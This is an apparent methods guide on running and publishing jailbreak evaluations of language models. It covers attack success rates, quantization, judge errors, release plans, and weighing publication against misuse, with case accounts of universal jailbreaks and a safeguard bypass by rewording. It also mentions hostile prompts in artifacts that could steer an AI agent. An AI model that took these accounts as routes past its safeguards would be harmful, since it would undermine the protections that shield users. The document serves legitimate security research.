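Stop rules determine when the program treats an answer as finished. If the local environment has the wrong rule, the model may finish its answer and then write the user's next message and its own reply to it. The judge then receives several invented turns and may find something harmful in a later one. A hosted model normally stops after the first answer, so it has fewer chances to produce something harmful.

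Time-outs can also make the hosted model look safer than it is. Many client libraries retry requests that time out. Detailed harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, so the requests that time out may include a disproportionate number of successful attacks. If the retry produces a refusal, the log contains only that refusal. The local program may have no time limit and keep every long answer.

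A company may also combine its hosted language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and an undisclosed method of choosing each word. Researchers see only the combined result, so they can't reliably attribute it to the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem. In the invented comparison, the weights behind the API could be just as easy to attack as the local ones, and a filter could account for the whole difference.

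### Counting blocked requests

Filters also make the success rate depend on whether blocked calls are counted. If the provider's filter had blocked 60 of the 1,000 calls, instead of the 40 listed in the example run record, and the judge had still found 120 successes, the rate would be 12.0% of all calls (120/1,000) or 12.8% of answered calls (120/940).

A gap of 0.8 points can reverse a ranking. If the local model has no filter and the attacks succeed 125 times in 1,000 attempts, its rate is 12.5%, so the hosted model looks safer by the first method of counting and less safe by the second. Neither difference is large enough to support a ranking with samples of this size, but papers often rank models on gaps this small.

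The 12.0% figure suits an evaluation of the whole service. The 12.8% figure suits an evaluation of the model alone, but it is accurate only if the blocked requests would have succeeded about as often as the answered ones, which is doubtful because a filter is meant to catch the most dangerous requests. Without the filter, there could have been anywhere from 120 to 180 successes, or 12.0% to 18.0%.

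A fairer comparison of the models would use the same prompts for both. If the 60 blocked calls were all five attempts at each of 12 prompts, the team could remove those prompts from the local results too. Suppose those prompts accounted for 24 of the local model's 125 successes. Its rate on the remaining 188 prompts would be 101 out of 940, or 10.7%, compared with 12.8% for the hosted model. This comparison leaves out the prompts that the filter flagged as most dangerous, so the paper should report it alongside the result for the whole service.

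If the API distinguishes between a blocked request and a blocked answer, the log should also record which occurred. A request filter acts before the model answers, whereas an answer may be blocked because the model has already complied.

### Running one model both ways

A team can measure much of the effect of its set-up by testing the same open-weight model on its own machine and through a hosting company's API. The weights are supposed to be identical, so any difference larger than chance must come from something else.

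Changing one thing at a time helps locate the cause of a difference in results. The team can first run the model directly in the local environment, then call it on the same machine through a local server such as Ollama, and finally send the same requests to the hosting company. If the results change at the second step, the likely cause is the server program or the template it applies. If they change at the third, the likely cause is the company's copy of the model, its settings or its filters.

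Suppose that the open-weight model has an attack success rate of 20% locally and 14% through the host. If the API-hosted model the team is testing has a rate of 12%, most of the eight-point gap between it and the local model could be due to the difference between local and hosted testing. The team shouldn't just subtract six points, however, because the API-hosted model's provider may use different filters and hidden instructions. The control gives a sense of how large a false difference can be, and a close match between its local and hosted results would make a mistake in the team's own code less likely.

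Michaelov and colleagues recommend hosted open-weight models to researchers who can't afford the hardware to run their own. They say these services solve the problem of unstable versions, and that some also provide the probabilities behind each word and more control over how the model generates text. The claim about versions seems too generous, because a host can keep a model's name while changing the precision of the weights, the template or the software that runs it. Unless the host identifies the exact files and promises to keep serving them, the researcher has to trust that the name still refers to the same model and setup.

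### What quantization can change

Precision matters because public copies of open-weight models are often quantized. Evertz and colleagues applied the secret-key attacks they had used on OpenAI's snapshots to three small open-weight models. They ran each model at several levels of precision and took two of the models from two distributions, Ollama's library and TheBloke, the name under which T. Jobbins publishes converted models. The figures are attack success rates.

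| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
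| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Unquantized | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

At 4 bits, one distribution of CodeLlama 7B revealed its secret in 15.49% of attempts and another in 58.16%. Without quantization, the rates were 18.21% and 19.39%. A paper that reports only "CodeLlama 7B at 4 bits" therefore doesn't identify which model was tested. The record also needs the source and exact version of the files.

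The experiment doesn't show why the two 4-bit versions differ. They may have been quantized by different methods, and the distributions may also have used different templates, default settings or software. The similar results without quantization suggest that the quantization method is responsible, but the other explanations remain possible because the unquantized and quantized files may have run with different settings. Isolating the cause would require running both 4-bit files in the same program with the same template.

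The similarity is also less certain than it appears. The paper reports 1,000 trials for each configuration, but all seven rates for TheBloke's CodeLlama correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 98. For example, 57 out of 98 is 58.16%, and 19 out of 98 is 19.39%. Four of the rates for TheBloke's Llama 2 fit the same pattern, which would be very unlikely if those tests had used about 1,000 trials. With only 98 trials, the unquantized rate of 19.39% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 28%. The gap at 4 bits is large enough that it would still be clear with 98 trials.

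The results also show no consistent link between lower precision and how easy a model is to attack. Ollama's version of CodeLlama was easier to attack at low precision, with the 2-bit and 3-bit files doing much worse than the rest. But Ollama's 2-bit Llama 2 had the lowest rate of all, and the unquantized Llama 3.1 did worse than its 8-bit version. Heavy compression can weaken a model's refusals, but it can also damage the model so badly that it can't repeat the secret correctly.

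These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a large model today. They also don't show that hosted services behave this way. Evertz and colleagues list the quantization of every hosted model they tested as "not disclosed by provider", so researchers can't rule out quantization as a cause when a hosted model's behaviour changes.

The paper's table of run settings lists Llama 2 7B twice, with different version codes, and never names CodeLlama. One of the entries is presumably CodeLlama under the wrong name, and a reader can find out which by looking up the version codes.

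### Whether to add an open-weight baseline

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and would let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without addressing the risks of using one. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues ask psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting.

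A milder version of the advice is to keep the closed model but add an open-weight baseline. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommends this so that other researchers can repeat at least part of the work on the same weights. Alvarado and Hufton (2026) take a similar position in *Don’t black box your research*. For *Patterns*, the data science journal they edit, they strongly prefer studies based on open models or, at a minimum, replicated with at least one open-weight model.

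OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, a model for writing code, is the standard example of the risk of relying on an API-hosted model. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by the time OpenAI announced the withdrawal in March 2023. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can't lose access to it this way.

A baseline also helps locate the cause when a security evaluation doesn't reproduce. Suppose a second team reruns the invented evaluation a year later and gets the original rate for the open-weight model but a much lower one for the hosted model. The prompts, the local code and the judge evidently still work, so the team can concentrate on the service and the code that calls it. If both rates have changed, the most likely cause is something the two halves share, such as the judge. Even a small, outdated open-weight model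 is therefore a useful baseline, provided that some attacks on it succeed and others fail.

The advice to replace the closed model doesn't work when that model is what is being studied. A company deciding whether to trust a hosted assistant with confidential documents needs to know whether that assistant leaks them, and it cannot find that out by testing Llama. Many security evaluations share this problem, which Alvarado and Hufton recognise in research on the social effects of AI, where they say switching to an open model "may answer a different question entirely".

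Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that something can happen, and think it appropriate to study deployed systems for the harm they may cause. But they consider closed models suitable for measuring or comparing performance only "in principle", if researchers can solve the problems of changing versions and hidden components. They rule out closed models entirely for studying a model's internal workings.

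These distinctions separate two kinds of claims in a typical security paper. One well-documented success is enough to support an existence claim, such as that a service revealed a secret on 4 May. Claiming that one model is safer than another requires stable versions and equivalent conditions. If the paper compares complete services, the hidden filters aren't a flaw, because they are part of what customers use. The comparison still can't show why one service did better, and its result may no longer hold after the next update.

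The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a result is worth having if it may soon be out of date. Michaelov and colleagues ask what anyone learns from a study whose conclusions aren't reliable. This objection is strong for a ranking that people will still cite two years later, but much weaker for a newly discovered vulnerability, because the provider can repair it and customers can protect themselves while the finding is still true.

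The choice of model should depend on the paper's claim. If a paper introduces a new attack method, its main results should come from open-weight models where possible, with tests on hosted models reported as demonstrations on a stated date. If it evaluates a particular service, that service has to be the main subject, and an open-weight model serves as a check on the procedure. The research question rarely requires a closed judge, and Blankvoort points out that studies with closed judges are especially exposed to model retirement. An open-weight judge is preferable if the team has shown that it labels responses accurately enough.

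### Generalising from a stand-in model

Researchers may be tempted to treat an open-weight baseline as a substitute for the hosted model. For example, a team might develop an attack on a small Llama model because it needs the weights or can't afford thousands of API calls, then claim that the attack also threatens GPT models. Evertz and colleagues call this the surrogate fallacy. The term also covers extending claims from one quantization level to another, or from an API to the corresponding chat website, when the researchers tested only one.

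They found the problem in 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed. It affected 14 papers entirely and 19 partly, and they judged it likely in the remaining one. Only five of the 34 discussed it.

This count is less reliable than the count of papers that didn't identify their models. The guidelines required an explicit claim, but counted very vague claims about language models in general as partial cases. Reviewers often disagreed about when a loose sentence becomes an unjustified generalisation, which is a matter of opinion. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was the lowest score for any of the nine pitfalls, compared with 0.69 for unidentified models. The safest figure to quote is probably the 14 papers affected throughout.

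Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another, but whether a particular attack transfers needs to be tested. If the team can afford only 50 calls to the hosted model, it can report those results with a suitably wide margin of error. They are better evidence about the hosted model than 10,000 attempts on a different model.

Attacks on CodeLlama 7B succeeded in 58.16% of attempts against TheBloke's 4-bit files, but in only 15.49% against Ollama's 4-bit version. The higher figure therefore can't be generalized beyond TheBloke's files and the conditions of that test to CodeLlama 7B as a whole. A claim about GPT-4o would need its own test, because GPT-4o has different weights, a different developer and unknown filters.

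## Choosing which data, outputs and results to release

The team in the invented evaluation must now decide which of its prompts, responses and labels to publish. Most of the hard choices concern the API-hosted model.

### What readers can check with each kind of material

Readers who have the source data can find out what the 12.0% is a percentage of. They can also check for duplicate prompts, requests that no text could fulfil and requests that a model would be right to answer. Outsiders can find such faults only by reading the prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, reports duplicates and impossible requests in many earlier datasets.

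A rerun also needs the exact attack prompts, and Chao and colleagues built their benchmark partly because many papers had withheld theirs. If the team withholds its prompts, outsiders can only attempt a replication. They can still check a little of the evaluation if the team describes how it chose the prompts and gives the number in each category.

Outside ratings preserve more information about a test set that is withheld. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared seven hosted models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Two outside experts rated each of 180 technical requests for viability and harmfulness. According to the report, they partly disagreed about the chemistry and explosives requests. Readers therefore know where the set is weakest without seeing it, though they have to trust the ratings.

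Releasing the model's outputs lets readers check how the published rate was derived from them. Readers can apply a different judge, count the answers that reached the length limit and decide whether a "success" contains anything useful. Without the outputs, they have to accept the judge's labels, and nobody can correct the judge's mistakes later. A sample of the outputs is the best substitute because it still lets readers estimate how often the judge was wrong.

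An API-hosted model's responses cannot be collected again once the provider has changed or retired the model, whereas a team can recreate lost analysis code or labels. JailbreakBench included two OpenAI snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-0125-preview, and the shutdown dates for both have passed. Anyone can still relabel their saved responses because Chao and colleagues' repository includes them with the prompts, labels, attack settings and number of queries.

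It's worth saving complete responses and all their metadata, even if the judge reads only part of the text, because readers can't examine text that the team never collected. JailbreakBench stopped each answer at 150 tokens by default, so its readers can't tell whether a longer answer would have become more harmful.

The individual labels are the most useful of the generated results. They let a reader recount the 120 successes, find out how many prompts produced them and calculate a margin of error, none of which is possible from the published 12.0% alone. If the team can't release the labels, a 200-line list showing how many of each prompt's five responses succeeded would still allow most of this checking.

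When a judge produces scores, the team should release those too. In the FAR.AI comparison, automated evaluators score each response from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. The thresholds for success are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. With the scores, readers could see how many successes would disappear if the last threshold were 0.6. All the evaluators run on GPT-5.4-mini, a hosted model, so the scores may be impossible to reproduce.

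Human labels are expensive to collect, and other teams can reuse them. Chao and colleagues published 300 test cases for judges, including 200 attack responses that three experts labelled with about 95% agreement. They compared six judges, whose agreement with the reference labels ranged from 56.0% for a program that matched text patterns to 90.7% for the open-weight Llama-3-70B. Because the cases are public, anyone can add a newer judge to the comparison.

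### Licences, personal data and provider terms

Legal and access restrictions can limit what researchers release, regardless of how dangerous the material is. Siddiq and colleagues found access or legal problems in 230 of the 640 papers they reviewed (35.9%), more than any other kind of problem. The share was 49.6% for papers from 2024 and 40.2% for those from 2025. Because this category covers approval requirements, unclear licences and any reliance on proprietary tools, the figures don't show how often a licence stopped researchers from sharing data.

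A prompt set on a public website may not be free to republish, since copyright usually applies even if its owner has attached no licence. Suppose 30 of the team's 200 prompts come from a collection that doesn't allow redistribution. The team can publish their identifiers, the exact version of the collection and a script that downloads the prompts from the original site. The script works only while the site exists, and Chao and colleagues note that crowd-sourced sites for attack prompts have already gone offline, so the team should also ask the owner for permission to deposit a copy in an archive.

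Recording where each prompt came from makes licences much easier to check. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 45 come from earlier collections, and the dataset lists the source of every request, so later users can tell which other licences to look up.

Personal data can appear in prompts that researchers copy from forums or shared conversations. Outputs can contain it too, because a model may repeat personal details from its training text even if the attacker didn't ask for them. A program can find most email addresses and telephone numbers, but a person has to look for stories that would identify someone. The team can replace each detail with a placeholder and mark the records it changed, but a rerun with an altered prompt no longer sends the same request.

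Replacing personal data with placeholders doesn't work when the evaluation tests whether a model reveals such data, because the removed text is the evidence. The team could instead publish the type of detail each response revealed and whether it matched a known source, then let a few approved readers verify the matches.

Provider terms can restrict testing as well as release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, and that confidentiality agreements suppress public disclosure. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he knows these problems firsthand and has an interest in changing the rules. If they are right, a team that publishes its outputs may be publishing proof that it broke the provider's policy. It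 should ask for written permission before testing.

Some providers also forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A team that releases the responses under a licence allowing any use might therefore seem to grant a right it doesn't have. It can avoid this by applying the open licence only to its own prompts, code and labels, and releasing the responses with a separate notice about the provider's terms. Terms change, so the team should save a dated copy of them with the run record.

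### What publication does to a test set

Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which raises scores on tests of ability. In a security test, a model may learn to refuse the published prompts, so the attack success rate falls even if new prompts of the same kind work as well as before. Chao and colleagues expected developers to train on their attack prompts and saw this as a benefit. Such training may well make models safer, but it also makes the prompts a worse measure of those models' security.

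They report that the success rate of one automated attack on GPT models fell to about 5% after they released their data, probably because of safety patches. A popular attack prompt from a public website succeeded on 90% of their requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, but on none to the two GPT models, and they suspect that OpenAI had blocked it with a patch. Neither result proves that OpenAI patched its models. The popular prompt also failed every time on Llama 2, whose downloaded weights OpenAI could not have patched, so ordinary safety training could also explain why it failed on the GPT models.

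A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random string that the team puts in every file of a test set so that developers can exclude those files from their training data. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string. A model that succeeds probably trained on a document containing it, but one that fails may still have trained on the prompts. Developers have to choose to filter for the string, and it is lost if someone copies the prompts into another collection without it.

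The team can also hold back some of its prompts. Suppose it randomly withholds 50 of the 170 it wrote itself and publishes the other 120. The original success rate was 12.0% in both groups (30 of 250 responses for the private prompts and 72 of 600 for the public ones). If a rerun on a later model gives 11.2% for the private prompts (28 of 250) and 2.0% for the public ones (12 of 600), the model has probably adapted to the published text. If both rates fall to 2%, a general improvement is more likely. The comparison is rough because the five responses to each prompt tend to resemble each other.

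The team sent all 200 prompts to the model provider's servers, so withholding prompts from publication doesn't hide them from the provider. The contract and account settings determine whether the provider may keep the prompts or train on them. A prompt the team has never sent stays secret, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

Secrecy also protects against only one kind of leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which a model can gain an unfair advantage on a test:

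- It trains on the test items themselves, including reworded or translated copies.
- It trains on the material from which the items came.
- It trains on later information that gives away the answer.
- It trains on so many similar items that it recognises the pattern.
- It finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping a test set private prevents the provider from training on the test prompts, but the provider may still train against the material that inspired them, such as forum posts. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public attacks they used because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording.

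The last route matters when the tested model can act on a computer. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) introduced the CUAHarm benchmark, which includes public verifiers that check whether an agent has completed a harmful task. An agent with internet access could look up how these programs work. The benchmark runs in an environment isolated from outside networks, so the agent can't do this unless it breaks out of that environment.

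Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing a statement about possible contamination with each score and accepting "unknown" as an answer. For a hosted model, that will often be the only honest answer about training data. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five routes to contamination. The two coders often disagreed (their median agreement score was 0.21, where 0 is chance), so the audit's more detailed counts are not very reliable.

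### Releasing part of the evidence

If the team decides it can't publish everything, because of these limits or the risk of misuse, it has several options between full release and secrecy. One is restricted access, where the team deposits the material permanently but gives it only to people who apply and qualify.

| Form of release | What readers can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
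| Full | The prompts, answers, labels and arithmetic | That the named model gave these answers and the team saved all of them |
| Redacted | The general content of each answer | That the deleted passages justify the label |
| Labels only | The arithmetic and the successes per prompt | That the labels are right |
| File hashes | That a file they see later is unchanged | Everything about the file until they see it |
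| Sample under restricted access | How often the judge was wrong, within a margin | The answers outside the sample |
| Reviewers only | Nothing directly | That the reviewers looked carefully |

Good redaction replaces details instead of deleting whole answers. In one of their published example requests, Timm and colleagues replaced the names of organisms with bracketed labels. Readers can see what kind of help the attacker wanted, but they can't tell whether the full request makes scientific sense.

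Publishing the 880 responses that the judge marked as failures and withholding only the 120 it marked as successes is risky, because judges miss some successes. The FAR.AI judge missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human labels. If the team's judge missed the same share and all 120 of its marked successes were genuine, there would be about 157 real successes, and about 37 of them would be among the 880 marked failures. Somebody has to read those 880 responses before the team publishes them.

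Sharing artifacts only with reviewers helps a conference decide whether to accept a paper. USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference, limits access to submitted artifacts to the committee members assigned to the paper. If the authors never release the artifacts publicly, later readers know that the committee accepted the paper but can't examine the evidence behind that decision.

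### What a hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The team can publish a hash of the responses on the day it collects them and keep the responses themselves private.

If the team later shows someone a file with the same hash, that person knows it is identical to the file the team hashed. If an independent archive recorded the date of the hash, the file must have existed by then, so the team cannot have edited the responses later, such as after a critic complained or the provider repaired the weakness.

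The hash doesn't prove that the model produced the responses, since a team could invent 1,000 answers and hash those. It also doesn't prove that the file is complete. The team could have run the evaluation three times and hashed only the most striking run. A hash provides no evidence that the labels are correct, and it can't be used to recover a lost file.

The team should hash each response separately, so that readers with access to 100 of them can check those without seeing the other 900. An outsider could work out some responses, such as a one-sentence refusal or a telephone number, by hashing guesses until one matched. To prevent this, the team can add a secret random string to each response before hashing it, then give approved readers the string along with the response.

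### Estimating the judge's error rate from a sample

Suppose the team publishes all 1,000 labels for the API-hosted model and gives approved readers access to a random 100 of the responses. The readers apply the judge's rule without seeing its labels and find that 8 of the 100 labels are wrong, so the estimated error rate for all 1,000 labels is 8%.

A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin for a percentage, and it works reasonably well when the counts are small. For an observed share p in a sample of n, the limits are

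(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 100, they are 4.1% and 15.0%. The judge therefore probably got somewhere between 41 and 150 of the 1,000 labels wrong, with 80 as the best estimate.

How this affects the 12.0% depends on the type of error. The true rate would be 4.0% if all 80 errors were failures that the judge marked as successes, and 20.0% if all 80 were successes that it missed. The readers therefore have to report the two kinds of error separately. For example, if the sample contains 12 marked successes, 3 of them wrong, and 88 marked failures, 5 of them wrong, scaling up to the full set gives 30 false successes and 50 missed ones, so the corrected rate is 14.0%.

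The group of 12 marked successes is too small. Three errors in 12 cases give an interval of 9% to 53% for the error rate, so the readers have learned very little about how far to trust a marked success. The team could instead check 50 randomly chosen marked successes and 50 randomly chosen marked failures. If 12 of the 50 successes were wrong, the interval would narrow to between 14% and 37%.

Such a sample needs weighting, because marked successes make up half of it but only 12% of the full set. If 3 of the 50 marked failures were also wrong, the sample would contain 15 errors in 100, but the error rate weighted by the real size of each group would be 8.2%. Weighting would change the share of real successes that the judge misses even more, from 7% (3 of 41) to 37%.

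In the FAR.AI audit, Timm and colleagues checked 600 responses and reported 89.0% agreement between the judge and human labels. They had selected 400 of the 600 so that the judge had marked about half as successes, and the error tables in their appendix use unweighted counts. If the judge marked far fewer than half of all responses as successes, it probably missed more real successes across the full test than the audit suggests.

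They also had people relabel every response on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, but not those on which the two agreed. This can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the 89.0% is probably slightly too high. Relabelling a random selection of the agreements as well would have removed the bias. They did well to have a second person label 20% of the sample independently, and the agreement score of 0.80 shows that people could apply the rule fairly consistently.

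Readers also need to know that the team didn't pick 100 responses that made its judge look good. The team can show this by first publishing hashes of all 1,000 records, together with a rule for turning a future public random number, such as a lottery result, into a list of 100 records to release. Readers can then use the hashes to check that the team didn't change the released records after the draw.

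### What three projects release

JailbreakBench, CUAHarm and the FAR.AI leaderboard differ greatly in what they give the public.

| Material | JailbreakBench, 2024 | CUAHarm, 2025 | FAR.AI leaderboard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and the attack prompts | All 104 tasks and the environment in which they run | Description, counts and a few example requests |
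| Harvested outputs | The response to each attack prompt | Not listed in the availability statement | Two abridged transcripts |
| Labels and judge | Labels, the judge's prompt and 300 test cases | The verifiers | Labelling instructions, totals and the judge's error rates |

Researchers can recompute JailbreakBench's results and, for models that still exist, rerun the evaluation. Other researchers were using its data within two months of the preliminary release. Its code and attack data are on GitHub and its requests are on Hugging Face. Owners can change or delete files on both sites, so citations of the data should name an exact version, and a permanent archive would be safer.

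The CUAHarm release is complete enough for a rerun. But unless the project has published its outputs elsewhere, readers can't recompute its results for hosted models that providers have since retired. The project asks people in its guidelines to use the benchmark only for safety research and evaluation, but its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't limit the purpose of use.

FAR.AI publishes a redacted report. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers of leading models and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. The affected providers also received the unredacted transcripts. FAR.AI doesn't list the complete set of responses among the material it offers, so even an approved reader may be unable to recalculate the results.

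FAR.AI's leaderboard counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, it lists 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can check the method and some of the arithmetic, including the margins of error, but has to trust FAR.AI for the rest, including the counts. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore too generous in calling the result "an independent, benchmarked measure anyone can check". Publishing the labels for each attack and request, with code numbers in place of the text, would have made that claim much more accurate.

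### A release plan for the invented evaluation

This plan assumes that the team considers its prompts safe to publish but hasn't read enough of the responses to release them all.

| Item | Release | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 120 prompts written by the team | Public, with a marker string | Anyone can inspect them and send them again |
| 30 prompts from another collection | Identifiers, version, hashes and a download script | The same, while the original site exists |
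| 50 held-back prompts | Approved readers only; hashes public | A later test of whether models have adapted to the public prompts |
| 1,000 responses from the API-hosted model | Random 100 for approved readers; all 1,000 in a closed archive with public hashes | An estimate of the judge's error rate, and wider access later if the risk falls |
| 1,000 responses from the open-weight model | The same | The same check; readers can also generate new responses to the prompts they have |
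| Labels and any judge scores for all 2,000 responses | Public | Recounting, rates per prompt and margins of error |
| Judge's rule, and its prompt if it is a model | Public | Labelling of other responses by the same rule |
| Readers' labels for the random 100 | Public, without the responses | A recount of the judge's errors |
| Run record, code and environment files | Public, without API keys | A rerun, while the model is available |
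| Provider's terms and any written permission | Dated copies in the closed archive; public summary | A check on what the team was allowed to do and share |

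## Weighing publication against misuse

The release plan above assumes that the hypothetical team's prompts are safe to publish. The team has to establish this for each item separately, because an item can cause harm in several ways, and a precaution against one may not prevent another.

### Four kinds of hazard

The most obvious hazard is attack text that works on a model still in service, because anyone who copies it can get past the same safeguards. Researchers call such an attack a jailbreak. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests, even in unrelated fields.

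The model's answers can also be dangerous to publish. If a response contains correct instructions for making a weapon, a reader can follow them without using the model or the attack.

Automated attack code writes or combines attacks and tries them on a model. Someone who has it can use it to look for new attacks after the published ones stop working.

Insecure code in the artifact endangers whoever runs the artifact, such as a reviewer or a student repeating the experiment.

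A provider's repair reduces the hazard from the attack prompts but not from the saved answers. Suppose the provider in the invented evaluation fixes the weakness, and the same 1,000 requests now produce 4 successes instead of 120. The prompts are then almost useless against that service, but any instructions in the 120 saved answers work as well as they did before.

| Hazard | Effect of a provider's repair | Main precaution |
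|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Large on that service, none on other models | Delay publication until the repair |
| Harmful content in outputs | None | Keep the dangerous passages out of the public release |
| Automated attack code | Stops the attacks found so far, perhaps not the next ones | Publish the code that computes the results without the part that searches for attacks |
| Insecure code in the artifact | None | Scan the code, fix it, and tell users how to run it safely |

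### Insecure code in research artifacts

Rani and Rossow (2026), in *On the Security of Research Artifacts*, measured the last of these hazards. They collected 509 artifacts from two leading 2025 security conferences, USENIX Security and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, and ran two automatic scanners on them, one for risky code patterns and one for packages with known vulnerabilities.

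The scanners raised 325,338 warnings of 1,744 kinds. Rani and Rossow took the 50 most widespread kinds, drew five examples of each at random, and checked all 250 by hand. They judged 146 to be false alarms and the other 104 (41.6%) to be relevant to security.

The 41.6% is a share of sampled warnings, which covered only the most common kinds, so it can't be read as the share of artifacts that are insecure. The 104 cases also vary widely in seriousness. Fifty were unsafe practices that had little effect in context. Another 20 were deliberate, such as a private key that a study of start-up software included for testing. Only 34, or 13.6% of the sample, could become exploitable, depending on how someone used the artifact. One of these was a tool that inserted an externally supplied address into a system command without checking it, so a malicious address could have run commands on the user's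 machine.

The most common weakness, which the scanners flagged in 242 of the 509 artifacts, was loading saved data in a way that can also run code hidden in the file. This matters for language-model evaluations because people share saved models and outputs. Saving outputs as plain text avoids the problem.

Rani and Rossow also built SAFE, a tool that uses a language model to judge from the surrounding code whether each warning is relevant. Its judgements of relevance matched theirs in 84.8% of the 250 cases, at a total cost of $14.79. It missed 12 of the 104 relevant warnings and classified none of the 20 deliberate cases as deliberate. SAFE can therefore help authors sort warnings, but a person still has to read the ones about attack code, because such code often looks dangerous on purpose.

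Their checklist covers whether the artifact handles external input, whether it restricts risky operations, whether its packages have known critical vulnerabilities, and whether the documentation explains where the code should run and which inputs it trusts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, adds that authors should document the code's network activity and remove permissive defaults as well as keys.

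This advice conflicts somewhat with reproducibility. A lock file also preserves any package version that later turns out to be vulnerable. Updating the package would make the artifact safer but could change the results. It is usually better to keep the old versions, warn users about them, and provide a container that runs without access to the network or personal files.

An artifact full of attack prompts also carries a risk that the scanners don't cover. Many people now ask an AI agent to install and run research code, and the agent may follow a hostile prompt it reads in the files. The authors can keep the prompts in clearly labelled data files and advise users to give any agent as few permissions as possible.

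### The case for release

Outside checks, such as Chouldechova and colleagues' re-examination of ten supposedly forbidden prompts, require access to the text. A few approved readers might have noticed the same faults without publication, but the owner of the material chooses those readers, and they usually look at it before anyone suspects a particular fault.

Public evidence also limits how far providers can judge their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate that severity because admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation.

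Publication can also improve defences. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adding 500 expert-guided attacks to the random attacks still produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At least two developers have evidently learned to stop these techniques, although they may have found some of the weaknesses on their own.

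A developer needs to see an attack to fix the vulnerability, but the public doesn't, so reporting the attack privately might achieve as much as publishing it, provided someone reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (then called xAI) a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and it rests on his account. Publication at least reaches developers who ignore private reports and those the researcher didn't think to contact.

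The remaining argument is that attackers gain little from a method they already know. This was the central issue in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that the US Commerce Department responded with export controls. The model was unavailable for three weeks.

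Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the bypass as a simple rewording. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same security holes. If those results are right, publishing the wording would have given attackers almost nothing. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor but admits that it knew very little about the specifics. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result and tested only a handful of other models. Its tests also can't rule out that the same wording would have revealed harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find.

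The suspension also complicates any evaluation of Fable 5. The model returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers. ThreatCluster says it blocks over 99% of attempts to use the bypass. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, and says they may change again. A team that tested Fable 5 in its first days therefore tested a different service from a team that tested it in July, even if the weights were identical.

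### The case for withholding

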